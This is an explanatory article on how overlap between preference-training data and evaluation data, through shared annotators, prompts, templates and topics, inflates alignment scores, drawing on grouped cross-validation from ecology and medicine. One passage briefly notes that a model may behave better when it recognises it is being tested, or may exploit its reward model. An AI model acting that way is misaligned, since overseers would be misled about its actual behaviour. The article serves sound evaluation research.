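# Leakage between preference training and evaluation, and how it inflates claims of alignment

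## What is leakage between preference training and evaluation?

Preference training is the stage of language model development in which developers tune the model toward answers that people, or other AI models, judge to be better. The training data consists of preference comparisons, each of which records one prompt, two or more answers to it, and a judgement of which answer is better. The person or AI model who makes the judgement is called the annotator, or "labeler" in many papers. After training, developers test whether the model has become more helpful and less harmful, and offer the scores as evidence that it is aligned with what people want.

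Leakage is a link between training data and test data that will be absent from the situation the test score should predict. The two sets of data often have a lot in common. The same contractors may supply the judgements for both, and the prompts may come from the same customers, reuse the same fixed wording or stay within the same subjects. The model may then do better on the test than it will with new users and their unfamiliar requests. Most work on leakage comes from outside AI alignment. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews from 17 scientific fields. Together, the reviews found errors in 329 papers, and leakage was a problem in every field.

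### From one comparison to a score

The route from a comparison to a published score is easiest to follow in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly every step. One sample prompt is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which a customer might have typed into OpenAI's trial interface. The researchers dropped near-duplicate prompts, kept at most 200 per user, and put all of a user's prompts in the same set (training, validation or test).

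If the career prompt went to training, language models wrote four to nine answers to it, and one of about 40 contractors ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so this prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. For most comparisons, the researchers collected only one contractor's opinion to save money.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that the annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

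P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices the annotators made. An answer's real merits raise its score, and so does anything else this contractor happens to like.

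Developers then train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to score well. The policy answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The contractor who ranked the career answers takes no part in this step, but their preferences still influence it through the reward model's scores.

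Training also produces many saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and developers have to choose one. Ouyang and colleagues chose the starting model for this last stage by its reward-model score on validation prompts. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta used their latest reward models to compare candidate versions in each round, and had human evaluators check only the major versions. The annotators' preferences can therefore affect the model through both training and the choice of checkpoint.

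The last step is testing the model. The InstructGPT researchers used prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, but most of the contractors who compared the answers came from the team that had produced training data. The researchers also ran a smaller check with contractors who had produced none.

Pipelines have grown longer since then, and test data can now influence the model at more points. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an open Amazon recipe with eight stages, ending in preference training. That last stage used a public reward model and 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. Every five steps, the team checked the reward on the prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, and it later reported win rates on the same benchmark. Monitoring the reward this way is harmless, but using it to decide when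 to stop training would let the test prompts shape the model. Something similar did happen in the coding stage, where the team carried forward the checkpoint with the highest score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, and reported that score, 75.9%, as the stage's result.

The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran correct and leaky versions of the same procedure on 2,047 tables of data. Using the test score to decide when to stop training raised the measured score by 0.008 on average, and using it to choose among model configurations raised it by 0.040, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of these datasets involved language models, and Roth leaves open whether the effects would be the same size for text.

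Developers also repeat this loop. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep revising their preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. Touvron and colleagues had annotators compare the new model with the previous one while collecting the next batch of training data, which gave them an evaluation "for free". They therefore used the same people's judgements as a test one week and as training data the next.

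### The three scores behind claims of alignment

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred. Guessing scores 50% when there are two answers and 25% when there are four, as in most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Even good reward models stay well short of 100% because annotators disagree. InstructGPT's training contractors, for example, agreed on about 73% of judgements. Touvron and colleagues held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch, and their reward models reached 63.2% accuracy on helpfulness and 64.5% on safety. Where annotators had marked the preferred answer "significantly better", accuracy rose to 80.7% and 94.3%.

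GPT-4 scored lower on the same two test sets, at 58.6% and 58.1%. Meta's reward models may have done better partly because they were more skilled at judging answers and partly because they, unlike GPT-4, had trained on comparisons from the same annotation effort as the test sets. The accuracy figures alone cannot separate these two explanations.

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or an AI model, prefers one model's answer to another's. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Chang and colleagues used an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and found that the win rate rose over the preference stage from 83.06% to 89.05% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on its creative writing prompts.

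Win rates depend on who judges and how ties are counted. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four AI judges preferred the trained policy to its starting point in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. The majority of a small group of human annotators preferred it in 50.7%, but they preferred the starting point in only 8.7% and called the rest ties. If ties are excluded, as in some papers, the human figure rises to about 85%, slightly above the 83% from the majority of the AI judges. Touvron and colleagues used their own reward model to judge Llama 2 against ChatGPT. They warned that it might favour Llama 2, repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as judge, and found a smaller advantage for their model.

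Pass rates on safety tests are the third kind of evidence. The tester sends the model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and counts how often it avoids giving one. The Llama 2 test used roughly 2,000 prompts. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. A model can pass by saying very little. Falcon, a rival model, had about the same violation rate as one of the Llama 2 models (around 4%), but its answers were typically only a sentence or two long and much less helpful. Touvron and colleagues add that the content standards behind the ratings were probably biased toward their own Llama 2 models.

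### Leakage depends on the claim

Whether a shared source counts as leakage depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. The people, prompts and topics to which a claim applies are its target population. Suppose 40 contractors produce the training comparisons and then judge the finished model on new prompts. This test is sound, at least as far as the annotators are concerned, if the claim is that the model pleases these 40 contractors, but it leaks if the claim is about people in general, who did not produce the training comparisons. Kapoor and Narayanan define dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns "a distribution that has the same dependence structure".

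Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific reference group for a specific application, and that they did not claim their contractors, customers or researchers were the right source of preferences. Someone who cites the 85% win rate as a fact about human preferences at large is making a broader claim, and the contractors' double role in training and evaluation matters for that claim.

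The same applies to safety. Meta ran repeated rounds of red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and used data from these exercises in training. On average, about 90% of the prompts that had provoked harmful answers from one version no longer did so in the next. This is a good way to check that known weaknesses have been fixed, but it would be a poor estimate of how the model handles an attacker with new ideas.

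Poor generalisation is a separate problem from leakage. Suppose a developer claims only that its model suits its English-speaking business customers, and tests the model on a fair sample of them. If someone else then deploys it to schoolchildren with disappointing results, the original score was still correct. The mistake was to assume that the score applied to a different population.

Inflation is the score on the test as run minus the score on the population the claim is about. If a reward model agrees with its training annotators on 78% of new comparisons and with previously unseen annotators on 71%, the inflation is 7 percentage points for a claim about people in general. A competing reward model, trained on other people's comparisons, might score 73% with both sets of annotators. A developer who chose between them on the original test would pick the first model, which scores five points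 higher there, even though it scores two points lower with new annotators.

In practice the second score is hard to get, and a drop between two tests can have causes other than leakage. Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses unseen human prompts, than on the older RewardBench. But the newer test also has harder tasks and four answers instead of two, so an unknown part of the drop comes from those differences. Isolating leakage requires changing only the link between training and test, as Roth did with the paired runs.

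Two other problems can make a model look better than it is, even when its training and test data have no source in common. The model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. It may also have over-optimised a reward model, which means it has found answers that score highly without being good.

### Why a random split rarely separates groups

A random split, the usual way to make a test set, shuffles the records and sets some aside. This keeps any single record from appearing in both the training and test sets. It does little to keep a group of records with a common source, such as the same annotator, user, template or topic, from being divided between the two.

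Suppose 40 annotators judge 250 comparisons each, 10,000 in all, and the developer sets aside a random tenth for testing. A typical annotator has about 25 comparisons in the test set and 225 in training. For a test comparison to come from an annotator unseen in training, that person's other 249 comparisons would all have to be in the test set too, and the probability of that is effectively zero. Even if the annotator had judged only five comparisons, the probability that the other four were also in the test set would be about 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand.

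If a group has m records and a random split puts a share q of the data in the test set, a test record from that group has no relatives in training with a probability of about q^(m−1). The split therefore always keeps a test record's group out of training when the group has one record, but only occasionally when it has two. Annotators and templates usually account for hundreds of records each, and users account for a number in between. InstructGPT's customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the reward model's training set, so splitting by user was worthwhile.

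Random splits remain common in preference research. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with judgements from 227 annotators, and makes its test set by shuffling the data and setting aside 2,000 samples. Each sample has four judgements, so the test set contains about 35 per annotator. This split may be fine for comparing training methods on a fixed pool of people, but it provides almost no information about new people. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which studies how to predict individuals' perceptions of a text, calls this an "instance split" and describes it as the traditional setup. Its alternative, an "annotator split", keeps every test annotator out of training.

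An annotator split is a type of grouped split, which assigns each group entirely to training or entirely to testing. Other sciences split data by patient or place in the same way. With the 40 annotators above, the developer could set aside four people and all 1,000 of their comparisons. The test would be as large as before, but it would depend on the tastes of only four people. An annotator split also requires a record of who judged what, which some datasets lack. *RE-PO* (2025) points out that MultiPref includes annotator identifiers but that its own datasets derived from UltraFeedback, another widely used collection, do not.

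The output of a random split does not show the problem. Roth makes this point about groups, places and periods of time, noting that shuffling destroys the structure that would have revealed the mismatch.

### Four sources that training and test can share

Annotators are the most direct link between preference training and evaluation, because their judgements define a good answer in both. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about what is known, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. A judge with the same instructions may score this hedging highly even when a customer would have preferred a plain answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that annotators' psychological state shifts their preferences, so the shared influence could even be temporary. This is only a hypothesis so far, but if it is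 right, a test with the same workforce under the same conditions would tend to have the same shift and so fail to detect it. AI annotators can also pass on their biases, and a related AI judge may share them.

Annotators may also write the prompts. Contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set, and at Meta the annotators wrote each prompt before choosing between the answers. One person then determines the subject, the wording and the preferred answer. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), all three evaluators reached significantly different results on their own team's prompts than on other teams' prompts. The direction of the difference varied among them, and the analysis does not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the evaluator.

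Templates are fixed pieces of wording or formatting that recur across many prompts. For InstructGPT's first training stage, contractors wrote general instructions, each with several worked examples, and the researchers built multiple training records from each set by varying the examples. If a random split had put records from the same set in both the training and test data, the test would have contained records very similar to the training data. A reward model can learn which style of answer wins under a given template and then pick the right answer on the test from style alone. Similarly, a policy can learn to refuse requests with a certain phrasing. It would then pass a safety test that uses that phrasing but might fail on the same request in other words.

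One person's prompts often concern the same project and call for the same sort of answer, so a model trained on some of them has an advantage on the rest. If the developer also counts users' approval as evidence, the people whose reactions shaped the model also judge it. Splitting the data by user, as OpenAI did, removes the first advantage, but it removes the second only if the approval also comes from users whose reactions did not shape the model.

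Topics can overlap even when the training and test data are separated in every other way. InstructGPT was tested on prompts from new customers, but they came to OpenAI through the same waitlist, which had started with the company's own employees. In the reward-model data, 45.6% of requests were for generating text, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. A high win rate on such prompts doesn't show how well the model does on other kinds. Meta collected prompts for Llama 2's safety test under the same risk categories it had used in safety training, so the pass rate mostly measures how the model handles dangers the developers had already thought of.

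The standard check for leakage detects only repeated text. *BridgeAlign* (2026), a typical example, compares its training queries with nine benchmarks, looking for near-duplicates and for n-gram overlap, which here means a run of 13 identical consecutive words. It finds 0.00% overlap and concludes that the evaluation is fair. That is reasonable evidence that prompts were not copied, but the check uses no information about who judged the answers, who sent the prompts or what the subjects were. It would return the same 0.00% if one group of 40 people had annotated both the training data and the benchmarks. Chang and colleagues ran a more thorough screen, which removed 4,187 of about nine million training samples, and they say it cannot rule out all leakage even of text.

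## What did ecology and clinical prediction learn about splitting grouped data?

Phones and wearable sensors can supply hundreds of records from each patient, so a random split of the records leaves almost every patient in both the training and test sets. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the danger with an imaginary study of four people. The two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second respectively, and the two with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records, and a model must predict from the speed in one record whether the person has the disease.

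Under a random split, the model gets every record right. For a test record with a speed of 0.4, the training data contain other records at the same speed, all from a healthy person, so the model only has to repeat their label. It has learned to recognise the four people in the data, which doesn't help it diagnose anyone else. Under a grouped split, the training data contain no records from the test person, and the most the model can learn is that faster walkers tend to be healthy. That rule works for the fastest and slowest walkers but fails for the two in between, so accuracy drops to about 50%.

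### The same data under both splits

Saeb and colleagues also compared the two splits on real data. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs, and the task was to identify the activity from the phone's motion sensors. There were 10,299 records of 2.56 seconds each, about 343 per person. The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it with cross-validation. They divided the data into several parts, or folds, and tested on each fold in turn after training on all the others.

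With random folds, the error was about 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. With grouped folds, it was 27% when the model trained on one person's records and classified another's movements. It fell to 9% with thirty people in two folds, and to about 7% with thirty folds, each trained on 29 people's records. The 7% is the fairest comparison with the 2%, because much of the 27% reflects how little a model can learn from one person. The random split also hid the benefit of recruiting more people, since its error was already about 2% with two.

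None of these figures comes from people outside the dataset. To find out which split gives the better forecast, Saeb and colleagues built a simulation in which they could create new subjects at will. Each simulated record has ten features, and the value of a feature is

y(s,r,n) = a·β(s) + b·u(s,n) + c·v(s,r,n) + d·ε(n)

- y(s,r,n) is the value of feature n in record r from subject s.
- a·β(s) is the effect of the disease. β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy subjects, and a is 0.5, so the disease shifts every feature by 1.
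- b·u(s,n) is a personal quirk. The simulation draws u once for each subject and feature, and it stays the same in all 100 of that subject's records.
- c·v(s,r,n) is variation within one person, with a new v for every record.
- d·ε(n) is an offset that all subjects share. It matters little, because d is only 0.1.

Saeb and colleagues varied b and c between 0 and 2. When b is large, a subject's ten quirks identify that subject, as an annotator's fixed tastes might in preference data. A model trained on half of someone's records can then recognize the other half and assign the right diagnosis. With few subjects, raising b alone therefore barely changed the error under a random split but steeply raised the error under a grouped split. They then tested each trained model on ten newly generated subjects. The grouped split had predicted this true error fairly closely, while the random split had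 put it much too low. The gap was widest with four subjects and narrowed, but did not close, as the number grew to 32, because it is harder to tell subjects apart when there are more of them.

To see how common the mistake was, the same researchers reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 used random splits and 34 used grouped splits. Among the 47 papers that gave usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% with random splits and 13% with grouped ones. The papers studied different conditions with different methods, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the paired runs on one dataset. Both kinds of paper had similar median citation counts (9 and 10.5), so the choice of split doesn't seem to have affected how much attention a paper received.

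### Dependent errors and stand-in predictors

Ecologists have the same problem with data grouped by herd, place, period or family of related species. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two faults that such groups can cause. One of its examples is a model that predicts hyena movements from tree cover.

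One fault is that the model's errors are correlated. Hyenas in a clan follow one another, and the model has no information about this, so if it is wrong about one animal, it will tend to be wrong in the same way about the rest of the clan. Standard formulas for confidence intervals assume independent errors. They count twenty hyenas from one clan as twenty separate pieces of evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow. Statisticians correct for this with a mixed model, which estimates a separate adjustment for each group.

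The other fault is overfitting to the group structure through predictors that are not causes. Each clan keeps to its own territory, and territories differ in tree cover, so the model can use tree cover as a stand-in for clan membership and wrongly attribute the clan's behaviour to the trees. Its errors then shrink and no longer show the group structure, so an analyst who inspects them finds nothing wrong. The predictions hold up while the clans stay the same but can fail completely for a new one. Roberts and colleagues consider this the more insidious fault, and found that mixed models and similar methods did not fix it.

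Their study of 43 female elk in Alberta shows this. The model predicted which habitats the animals would use and already adjusted for each elk. When the researchers split the satellite positions at random, the model's performance looked outstanding. When they kept all of an elk's positions in one fold, the score was clearly lower on average and varied much more from fold to fold. A stricter split, in which elk in different folds also had separate home ranges, did not lower the score further. They concluded that the individual elk was the right unit to split by. Other researchers who are unsure what counts as a group could try larger and larger groups until the score stops falling.

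A bad split can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude through a three-parameter formula, plus variation shared by close relatives. Several methods, including random splits, identified the right formula in only 12% to 18% of simulations, usually because they selected a formula that was too complicated. A regression that accounted for ancestry identified it in 60%, and splits by ancestry also did well. But the regression underestimated its own prediction error, so the researchers preferred grouped splits for estimating that error.

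### New groups and new conditions

A grouped split can unintentionally make a test harder. Suppose a researcher tests a model of where a tree species grows by holding out the northern third of a country. The test then covers new places, but also colder weather than any in the training data. Predicting within the range of conditions in the training data is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation, which is usually harder. A researcher who only wants to fill gaps in a map of familiar climates would get too pessimistic a score from this test.

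Roberts and colleagues therefore treat the two choices separately. One is whether to hold out whole groups, and the other is whether to hold out whole ranges or combinations of predictor values. Their table gives the error that each combination estimates correctly:

| | Groups divided at random | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor values divided at random** | Interpolation error, if the data have no group structure | Interpolation error, if the data have group structure |
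| **Whole ranges of predictor values held out** | Extrapolation error, if the data have no group structure | Extrapolation error, if the data have group structure |

In a clinical study of people aged 40 to 70, a new patient of 55 belongs in the top right cell and a new patient of 85 in the bottom right. A random split can still be fair if the model will only make predictions for the individuals and conditions it was trained on. Roberts and colleagues say researchers must hold out whole groups if the model will be used for new groups or to support claims about causes. To avoid extrapolation, researchers can keep the groups no larger than necessary and spread them over the folds so that every fold covers a similar range of conditions.

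It is hard to know how far apart training and test sites need to be. Roberts and colleagues modelled the habitat of Douglas-fir in western North America from climate data, and found that the model's errors were unrelated at sites more than about 220 km apart. Accuracy kept falling as the gap between training and test sites grew well beyond that distance, although the usual rule would treat 220 km as enough. The difference in climate was too small to explain the drop. The researchers suspect that competition, disease and local adaptation vary by region, and that the model had partly learned their effects through its climate variables. They therefore advise looking for group structure in the raw data, and treating the distance at which a model's errors become unrelated as the minimum gap.

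### A map that could only predict near its own data

Climate scientists use maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare, to estimate how much carbon forests hold. The two main maps of tropical forests both had good reported accuracy but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) blamed random splits. They averaged inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries over one-kilometre squares, then trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 satellite, climate, terrain and soil variables. For the grouped split, they divided the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across.

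| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Grouped split, 44 clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | – | 82 |

R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for. The model explains more than half of that variation when tested with the random split, but is barely better than predicting the average biomass for every square when tested with the grouped split.

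The researchers then removed all training squares within a set distance of each test square. R² was about 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km. A second model, given only the coordinates of each square, did about as well at every distance. The 36 variables also predicted a square's location with an error of about 25 km. The first model had apparently used satellite and climate data to locate each square and then predicted something close to the biomass of its neighbours, much as the walking-speed model had identified individual patients.

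Training a model on only group membership or location is also an easy way to check other people's results. A published world map of nematode worms had an R² of 0.86 under a random split, with 73 predictors. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 on the same data with coordinates alone. They argue that existing biomass maps would be no better than simple interpolation between sampled places, and that the models behind them should not be trusted in distant regions or future conditions, though they do not say the maps are wrong.

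### Does a grouped split create a new problem?

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper, published their disagreements alongside it in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), which includes the original researchers' reply.

Little argues that a grouped split can break cross-validation's assumption that training and test records come from the same distribution. If people differ a lot, holding out a whole person guarantees that the two sets differ. His example is a set of speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. On the feature he examined, every person's values differed significantly from everyone else's, but successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average). He concludes that the records were effectively independent, so the usual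 reason for a grouped split did not apply. The higher error under a grouped split might then be underfitting, because removing a person also removes information the model needs.

Whether this is right depends on whose records the model will be used on. Little's statistical model assumes that all records come from one mixture of people, each with their own distribution. If future records come from the same people, a random split is correct. But a diagnostic clinic sees new patients, who will differ from the training patients about as much as held-out patients do, so its test should include the mismatch Little measured. The low correlation between successive recordings doesn't remove the problem. In Saeb and colleagues' simulation, a subject's records vary independently around values specific to that subject, which is enough for a model to identify the subject.

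Little's other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that a grouped split may reveal that a model relies on a confound (a misleading feature that happens to go with the diagnosis) but does not remove it. The split also fails to reveal some confounds. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than all the patients, a model can learn to detect age and still do well on held-out people, because they show the same pattern. Readers might then accept the result because the researchers used the approved split. Little would rather run both splits, treat an unexpected gap between their scores as a warning, and look for the confound and fix it. He adds that scores from a handful of held-out people are very noisy.

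Saeb and colleagues reply that with a small random split one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses, since any feature that identifies a person would work. They argue that if a study recruits people at random from the target population, a held-out person is practically the same as someone who never took part. This answers the complaint about distributions, but only for studies that recruit that way, and the study with younger healthy people does not. They also reject random splits for predicting a known patient's future, because the training data would include records from after the date of the prediction. They would instead train on the patient's earlier records and test on the later ones.

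They concede that even if the model has never seen the held-out people, its developers have, and they may adjust the model until it does well on them. They propose either a large test set that stays sealed from the start or a replication study registered in advance. Nested cross-validation is a partial remedy. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) demonstrates it on 41,121 hospital visits. An inner round of cross-validation chooses the model's settings, and an outer round tests the result on data that played no part in the choice. Wilimitis and Walsh found that this makes performance estimates less optimistic but requires more computing. With grouped data, both rounds would have to keep groups whole, or the inner one would favour settings that help the model recognise people.

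Saeb and colleagues recommend grouped splits for diagnosis and splits by time for prognosis, whereas Wilimitis and Walsh suggest that a random split may suit diagnosis at a single visit and a grouped split may suit prognosis. Because the names of the tasks can confuse, it is safer to choose a split by asking whether the model will already have data on the person when it makes its prediction.

### Why one person is too small a test set

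Varoquaux agrees with Saeb and colleagues that a diagnostic tool for new patients needs a test on new patients. He puts the choice in a formula, which in its simplest form is

y = X·w + Z·u + e

Here y is the outcome, X is the data available for prediction, Z is the confound (such as which patient a record belongs to), and e is noise. The weights w and u determine how much X and Z contribute. If the model will be used on new patients, the score should average over the possible values of Z, and each patient's records must all be in the training set or all in the test set. If the model will be used on patients it was trained on, the score should take Z as given, and each patient should have records in both sets.

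Varoquaux warns about the popular practice of leaving out one subject at a time. He says the large number of folds does not make up for the tiny test sets, though researchers often assume it does. He recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, with many repeated splits. The number of people matters because a model's accuracy can vary between patients. If the standard deviation between patients is 15 percentage points, average accuracy has a standard error of 7.5 points with four test patients and 2.5 points with 36. Collecting more records from the same four people would hardly reduce this error.

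Varoquaux also gives an example of testing for a confound that no grouped split would expose. Researchers wanted to predict people's age from brain scans, but older people move more in the scanner, and movement affects the image. A model could therefore do well on new people just by detecting movement. The researchers built a test set in which age and movement were unrelated, and showed that the predictions still worked. Varoquaux advises against restricting the training data in the same way, because the model would have less to learn from and movement could still easily mislead it.

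### The case for sampling the target itself

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues reject the grouped splits that Ploton and colleagues had used. They point out that a map's accuracy is a property of a definite area. One could in principle measure every square, compare it with the prediction and average the squared errors. Since this is too expensive, one should measure a probability sample, in which every square has a known, nonzero chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate for the whole map, for the same reason that a properly drawn opinion poll does for a population. Test squares can lie right beside training squares because some squares on the map do too, and the sample includes them in the right proportion.

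They tested this on a biomass map covering 928 by 1,642 km of the Amazon basin, and treated the map as the truth. They trained a random forest on 500 squares, estimated its error in several ways, and compared each estimate with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of the training squares.

| Method | Training squares evenly spaced or at random | Training squares in clusters |
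|---|---|---|
| Separate probability sample | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random split | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Grouped split, or a buffer around each test square | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |

The grouped methods failed because they only tested the model far from its training data, while much of the map was close to that data. Wadoux and colleagues consider this problem unavoidable, because keeping training and test data further apart forces the model to extrapolate more.

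The experiment shows that a grouped split is not always the more accurate choice. But random splits did well only when the training squares covered the whole map evenly, and real data are seldom spread that way. The forest inventories in central Africa, for instance, came in dense patches with large gaps between them. Probability sampling also requires access to the whole target population, which is feasible for squares on a map but much harder for patients who have not yet fallen ill.

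### Matching the test to the task

Later work has largely reconciled the two sides. Wadoux and his co-authors returned to the problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). According to *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026), random splits were too optimistic for clustered data in this and several other simulation studies, and grouped splits were too pessimistic unless the clustering was strong.

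Linnenbrink and colleagues think that a test should be as difficult as the job the model will do, and that both sides were wrong to argue about independence. Most jobs, they say, fall somewhere between pure interpolation and pure extrapolation. Using distance as a rough measure of difficulty, they calculate how far every place on the map is from the nearest training point. They then choose the folds so that the distances from test points to their nearest training points follow the same pattern. This method is called k-nearest neighbour distance matching.

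Suppose a model is right 90% of the time close to its training data and 60% of the time far away, and half of the target area is close and half is far. Its accuracy over the whole area is then 75%. If the data come in dense clusters, a random split tests only close places and gives an estimate of 90%, while a split by cluster tests only distant places and gives 60%. A test with the same mix of distances as the target area would give 75%. A related approach keeps an ordinary split but gives more weight to test points that resemble the places where the model will be used.

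Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with four layouts: random, biased (with some areas left out), clustered, and confined to one region while the predictions were for another. The matched split gave reliable estimates in the first three. In the fourth, all the splits were too optimistic, including the grouped one, so a grouped split doesn't guarantee a worst-case estimate. If the target differs from every group in the data more than those groups differ from each other, no split can reproduce the difficulty of predicting for that target.

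In such cases, they recommend a narrower claim. They measure how much each new case differs from the training data, and apply the test score only to cases that differ no more than the test cases did. They call this region the model's area of applicability. A random split on clustered data gives a high score but a small area, because it tests the model only on near neighbours of the training data. Linnenbrink and colleagues still accept Wadoux and colleagues' central point that only a probability sample from the target area gives an unbiased estimate, and they describe every kind of split as a substitute for one.

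### Testing across hospitals

Hospitals differ in their equipment, procedures and patients, so a split by patient only shows how a model does on new patients at the same hospitals. Saeb and colleagues say that a claim about other hospitals requires a split by hospital.

The usual way to do this is internal-external validation. With data from five hospitals, researchers train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every hospital. The validation is internal because all the data belong to one study, and external because each test uses a hospital left out of training. The researchers then train the model they intend to publish on all five hospitals, so they don't test that final model itself. Roberts and colleagues discuss the same practice in ecology and expect the earlier scores to slightly underestimate the final model's performance, since it learns from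 more data.

The spread of the scores is as useful as their average. Suppose the five hospitals give 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. The average of 0.77 hides the low score at the fifth hospital, and anyone considering the model for a sixth would want to know what went wrong there. Leaving out one hospital at a time gives more stable scores than leaving out one patient, because each test set may contain thousands of people. Even so, five hospitals give only a rough idea of how much hospitals vary, and those that join a research project may not be typical. Some medical databases cover enough sites to give a much better estimate. One used to develop a British heart-disease score covers 1,309 general practices.

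### What clinical reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use checklists to make sure that papers describe their methods properly. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents the main checklist for prediction models, replacing a version from 2015. According to its glossary, there should be "no overlap in participants between the training and evaluation data", and the evaluation data should represent the people the model is meant for. Authors should name the target population, report whether they divided the data, and identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. If the outcome requires judgement, they should also describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who judged it.

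Collins and colleagues say explicitly that these reporting rules do not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. The item on dividing the data does not cover whether authors split by record, patient or hospital. Another item covers how they handled differences in performance between hospitals or countries, but they need to report the results only "if examined".

A companion checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, is stricter about hospitals. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) asks for performance "overall and for each cluster", with a measure of uncertainty, where a cluster may be a hospital, a region or a study. It also asks authors to say so if they cannot account for clusters, for example because nobody recorded which hospital each patient came from. The checklist does not cover repeated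 measurements of the same person, as in Saeb and colleagues' paper. For those, authors have to rely on the rule about participants in the TRIPOD+AI glossary.

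## Do models score higher with annotators they were trained on?

The most direct test for annotator leakage is to train a reward model on some annotators' judgements and compare its accuracy on those annotators with its accuracy on others. OpenAI ran this test on InstructGPT in 2022 and found a small drop. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reported drops of up to 23 points on question-answering data. Much of the difference between these results seems to depend on whether the annotator can be identified from the text.

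### The two InstructGPT experiments

Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and cross-validated their reward models, holding out one group at a time. The models predicted 69.6% (± 0.9) of the held-out contractors' choices and 72.4% (± 0.4) of the training contractors' choices. Each group was held out once and used for training the other four times, so the gap can't come from one group having had easier comparisons.

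The reward models' accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6% when they were tested on the preferences of colleagues of the annotators they were trained on. Guessing would score 50%, so the 2.8-point drop is 12.5% of the models' original 22.4-point advantage over guessing. If the two margins of error are independent, the loss is between 8% and 17% of that advantage.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the 72.4% as accuracy on the preferences of "labelers in their training set", which could mean new comparisons from those people or the same ones the reward models were trained on. If they were the same ones, some of the gap comes from memorising those comparisons rather than from learning the annotators' preferences.

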